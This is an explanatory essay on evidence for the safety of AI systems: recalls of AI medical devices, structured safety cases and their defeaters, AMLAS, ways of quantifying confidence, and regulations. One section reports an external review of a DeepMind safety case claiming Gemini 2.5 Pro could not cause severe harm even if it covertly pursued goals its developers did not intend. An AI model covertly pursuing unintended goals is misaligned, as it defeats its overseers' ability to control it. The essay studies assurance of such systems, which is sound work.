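*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Their makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), and half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorization. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance.

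Both studies suggest that makers more often recall devices for which they reported no clinical testing. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The difference is plausible, but companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways, so requiring a study might not eliminate the difference.

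Recall counts are a poor measure of how often models err. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of devices that are software alone. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes about three-quarters of 113 recalls to software, but its examples include ordinary malfunctions such as lost scans and delays in starting the hardware, as well as non-software problems like low battery life. A model that works as designed but misses tumours in one group of patients may never prompt a recall. Updates can prevent recalls, but they can also cause them. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that software changes contributed substantially to recalls.

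Reports of adverse events are even less informative about how often models fail. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, and most concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor. Their makers may report more diligently, so these aren't necessarily the worst devices. Nobody knows how often people use each device, so the reports can't be turned into rates. None of the reports included the event's location, which matters because a model's performance can vary between hospitals. Two reports described deaths, but with no apparent connection to the device.

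The FDA's reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Concept drift and poor performance in one group of patients fit none of these well and are hard for any one person to notice. A radiologist who overrules a wrong output has no injury to report, and a patient whose cancer the model missed may learn of it a year later at another hospital. To find such failures, a hospital would have to record every output with the model version that produced it, then match these records to later diagnoses, including those made elsewhere.

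## Safety cases: combining the evidence

A hospital that has test results, a runtime monitor and a year of matched records still has to decide whether these together justify using the system. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) follow a common definition in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* and define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

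*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one stop sign in 500". *Evidence* is material that establishes facts, like a test report or a proof. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A safety case also rests on *assumptions*, which its authors leave unsupported. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), authors are expected to state them explicitly.

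### A short case for sorting X-rays

Suppose a hospital's night radiologist reads X-rays in order of arrival and gets through all of them by morning. The hospital wants a model to pick out likely pneumonias. The radiologist would read those within an hour and leave the rest for the day shift. The top claim is that sorting X-rays this way is acceptably safe for emergency patients. Four smaller claims support it:

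| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Sorting is safe enough if at most 2% of patients with pneumonia wait until morning | Review by emergency doctors |
| 2. The model misses at most 2% of pneumonias | A test on 600 patients with pneumonia, of whom it missed 5 |
| 3. The test patients resemble the hospital's own | Comparison of ages, scanners and severity of illness |
| 4. Staff will notice if the model gets worse | Radiologists reread a random sample each month |

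The safety case depends on the radiologist reading every selected X-ray within an hour, and on the diagnoses in the test data being right. Five misses in 600 is a rate of 0.8%, and the true rate is below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, so the case's second claim looks sound.

In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Suppose a reviewer finds that only 12 of the 600 test patients were children, while children make up a tenth of the hospital's pneumonia patients. The model caught all 12, but that result is compatible with a miss rate among children of up to 22%. At that rate, the model would miss about 3% of the hospital's pneumonias overall. The third claim fails, and the top claim is no longer established, even though nobody has seen the model miss pneumonia in a child. Testing another thousand adults wouldn't help. The hospital could test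 the model on about 150 children, or restrict the claim to adults and have the radiologist read every child's X-ray at night.

A gap in the requirements does more damage. The developers trained the model to find pneumonia, so it leaves an X-ray showing a collapsed lung in the morning pile. Before the change, the radiologist would have reached that X-ray during the night. The second, third and fourth claims can all be true while the top claim is false, because the first claim omits a way that sorting can hurt people. More testing on pneumonia would not reveal this gap, but an analysis of when it is unsafe to leave an X-ray until morning probably would.

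### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a learned component into four categories. The first is direct measurement of the failure rate on representative tests, which is rarely enough alone because the tests may miss rare triggering conditions. The second is evidence about the model's particular weaknesses, including whether its errors cluster and how much noise it tolerates. Testers can use this evidence to decide where to look and how far to trust a measured rate. The third covers measures that work during operation, such as comparing camera and radar outputs. The fourth covers design measures, such as balancing the training data or narrowing the operating domain. Developers have to use evidence from the first two categories to confirm that a design measure worked.

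Burton combines the evidence in a formula, simplified here:

$$\left(E_k \ge VT_k \;\text{ and }\; OT_k \ge DC_k \;\text{ for every } k\right) \;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; 1-\lambda \ge AC$$

For each kind of weakness *k*, *E_k* is the model's test result and *VT_k* is the target for it. *OT_k* is the share of the resulting errors that the operational measures catch, and *DC_k* is the share they need to catch. On the right, λ is the system's failure rate and *AC* is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest acceptable share of inputs handled safely. The arrow is inductive, meaning the left side makes the right side likely but does not prove it. Burton calls the remaining step a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible.

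The formula lets developers trade one kind of error for another. Software can often filter out a phantom pedestrian later, but recovering a real one that the detector missed is harder. Developers may therefore accept more phantoms in exchange for fewer misses.

The categories also affect each other. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in a long test and the radar catches 90 of them. The developers then add night images to the training data, which removes 60 of the misses, all of which the radar would have caught. The radar now catches 30 of the remaining 40, so its coverage has fallen from 90% to 75%. The detector misses 60% fewer pedestrians, but the car still fails to detect ten. A team that still assumed 90% coverage would report only four.

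Burton doesn't give a general way to set the targets or measure the size of the leap. He blames slow progress on a split between safety engineers and machine-learning researchers. The engineers had published argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, while the researchers had improved individual metrics without showing that the improvements lead to acceptable safety.

### The six stages of AMLAS

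AMLAS, from the University of York, organizes the work by stage of development instead of by type of evidence.

| Stage | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements fall to the learned component, given the other safeguards and the people involved |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements for the model preserve the meaning of those safety requirements |
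| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | That the type of model and the training process are suitable, and that the chosen model passes internal tests |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen, or by mathematical proof |
| 6. Deployment | That the component still meets its safety requirements inside the complete system |

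At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a ready-made piece of a safety case with blanks for the details. If a result is bad, the team can return to any earlier stage.

In one of the guidance's examples, a car's detector has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. By the end of stage 2, the team has translated this into requirements that include detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing them within five pixels of their true position. The team has to justify this translation in writing, so a reviewer can ask why 0.93 is enough.

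In stage 3, the people who collect data for the later verification look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep these data from the model's developers, who could otherwise train it to handle those particular images without fixing the weakness that caused the failures.

Stage 3 should also expose many of the gaps that defeat a top claim. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of whose training data came from men. A team that had written down a requirement for balance between the sexes would have found the problem before training. But no dataset covers everything. Combining 43 road signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 possibilities. AMLAS allows gaps if the team explains why they don't matter, so the safety case depends heavily on how critically someone reads those explanations.

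The stop-sign example that Hawkins later wrote for BSI contains two such explanations that a critical reader might reject. The car was meant for British roads, but the images came from Germany. The team removed images of signs that Britain doesn't use, but this didn't add the British signs that Germany lacks. Most of the signs are also probably on the wrong side of the road for Britain, because Germans drive on the right. Another requirement called for equal numbers of images of every British sign. The dataset had too few images of the various wildlife warnings, so the team merged them into a single class. This made the classes more balanced but still didn't meet the requirement as written. The two changes may not matter much for stop signs, which have the same shape in both countries, but a reader would have to know that to accept the case.

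The first argument pattern in AMLAS includes the assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, which must be supported in the safety case for the whole system. If those requirements are wrong, the X-ray sorter could pass all six stages and still leave X-rays showing collapsed lungs until morning.

The method also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to programs that learn by trial and error. The stages are harder to separate for these programs, because the reward developers choose in stage 4 influences which situations the program explores, and so what data it learns from in stage 3.

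### Patterns for newer systems

Some experimental driving systems use one model to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into steering and braking. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two argument patterns for these vision-language-action (VLA) systems. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions. The other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones, which matters because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim.

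Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to a system called SimLingo, dividing each claim among nine situations such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. The division is useful because an instruction that is safe in one situation can be deadly in another. But the safety case covers SimLingo only in a driving simulator, so it can't support a claim about real roads. To build the case, the analyst must find suitable support in the system's documents for each lowest-level claim, but the procedure has no step for contrary evidence. Yu and colleagues expect the claims to help analysts identify remaining deficits, but an analyst who followed the procedure literally would look only for confirmation.

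Lee and colleagues take a more general approach, classifying claims, arguments and evidence for AI systems and providing templates for combining them. They argue that traditional safety cases depend on a fixed design and known ways of failing, whereas developers of large AI models discover many capabilities only after training. The organization that uses a model may not control its updates, so the system can change after the case is finished. In one of their patterns, for situations with no agreed right answers, the developer argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This is practical, but it shows that the new system is safe only if the old one was, and the old one may never have had a safety assessment.

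The worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone. A shared vocabulary should make safety cases easier to compare, but one worked example can't show whether reviewers who use the templates find more flaws.

### A number for confidence

Someone who reads a finished safety case still has to decide how far to believe it. Some people want a probability that the top claim is true, which is different from the failure rate stated in the claim. The test of the X-ray model gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1.7%, but this only allows for luck in which patients the test included, not for the chance that the diagnoses were wrong or that somebody forgot about collapsed lungs.

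The best argument for putting a number on confidence in a safety case is that people have to act on their confidence anyway. A number can help them decide which doubt most deserves further work and when to stop, and it can reveal that a long argument is weaker than it looks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a case about whether an AI model could help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 parts would need 99.95% confidence in each, which few people could honestly claim for a judgement about the future.

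If *d_i* is the doubt about part *i*, the probability that every part is true lies between two limits:

$$1-\sum_i d_i \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i\,(1-d_i)$$

With seven parts and a doubt of 0.7% about each, confidence in the whole case lies between 95.1% and 99.3%. The lower limit holds however the doubts are related, so an analyst doesn't have to assume independence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) uses bounds of this kind and treats parts differently depending on how independent and diverse they are. Independence matters most when a case offers two separate arguments for one claim. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and they are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. If they share a flaw, that chance can be as low as 90%.

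The standard objection to quantifying confidence in a safety case is that the precision is invented. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They list no empirical assessment for ten of them. The inventors had usually shown one example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway looked for cases in which the methods gave implausible results and found some for nine of the twelve.

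For example, one of the twelve methods calculates confidence in a claim as a weighted average of confidence in the things that support it. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure of three of the X-ray sorter's four claims but only 10% sure of the first, having thought of collapsed lungs. With equal weights, the average is 77%. But the top claim needs all four, so the reviewer's confidence that the argument holds can't be above 10%.

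Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids the counterexamples from the NASA report, which is an improvement but doesn't show that the method's numbers are accurate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare a confidence figure to a weather forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20. The forecaster can check that record every day, but nobody has a comparable record of how many safety cases rated at 95% turned out to be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also propose having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

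### A record of doubts

The other school wants authors to write down every serious doubt and show how they resolved it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, asks them to search actively for these doubts, called defeaters, so that they don't simply collect evidence for what they already believe. The aim is a case with no credible doubt left that could change the conclusion. A recorded doubt such as "only 12 children in the test" is more useful than a figure such as "82% confident" because it identifies what is wrong and therefore what to fix.

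But a list of resolved doubts can be long and still omit the important one. Somebody has to judge which doubts are credible, and that person may want the system approved. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up in the years before the accident, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

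A number wouldn't have fixed that, because the same people would have chosen it. The two schools also disagree less than the dispute suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby, who now offer a way to calculate confidence, still put logical soundness and challenge by critics first, and use probability mainly to compare costs and to find weak parts of an argument. That order seems right, because multiplying probabilities is pointless while a known defeater stands. Once the known defeaters have been resolved, rough numbers can show where to look next.

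### Whether safety cases work

Britain adopted safety cases after a committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules were often out of date and encouraged people to comply without thinking, as Graydon and Holloway recount. Offshore oil and the railways followed in later decades. The British approach also introduced risk assessments, safety management plans and independent audits, so a drop in accidents would not show how much the written argument contributed. A controlled comparison of similar systems with and without safety cases would be better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be one.

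An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case provides more evidence that reading a safety case critically reveals flaws. In 2025, the company published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm even if it covertly pursued goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed it for about one day a week over three months.

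The reviewers could not tell what the safety case covered. It didn't define whether the system was only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. It applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees. It also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. DeepMind had described some ways that harm could arise, but in narrative form, without a structured hazard log listing causes, consequences and severity. Nor did it argue that the list of dangers was complete. As with the collapsed lung, good test results on the listed dangers are little evidence of safety from a danger that isn't on the list.

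The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit, and its openness made their criticism possible. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist but be unpublished. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They also used Assurance 2.0, which one of them had helped create.

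The review gives some idea of which activities are worth the effort. Many of the main concerns came up when the team members first read the case on their own, although they had just studied how safety cases should work. Two of them later tried a formal method for weighing the evidence. They found the exercise valuable but could not use its outputs directly, and the team published no numerical estimates because the inputs were too subjective. It is hard to say how much the formal structure added, because no second team reviewed the case informally for the same number of hours.

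### What regulators require

Regulators increasingly ask for the contents of a safety case, though not all of them use the term. Many countries outside the United States follow vehicle rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. Manufacturers must document how their design deals with hazards, and the approval authority audits the documents. In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a much broader draft regulation for automated driving systems, centred on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. A vote on the draft was planned for June 2026.

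Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than matching average drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations. The government first aimed to have the system running by 2026, then postponed this to the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots allowed earlier. A non-binding code of practice already recommends that operators prepare a safety case for trials on public roads.

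Medical rules vary more. The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014 but has no general requirement that AI devices have one. A change control plan covers only planned updates. European device makers must submit a risk analysis and clinical evidence but need not connect them in a single argument. In England, the national standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to produce a clinical safety case.

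The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, provide for human oversight and document how they meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't require a safety case by name. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the actual deadlines depend on any amendment to the Act. The duties largely don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.
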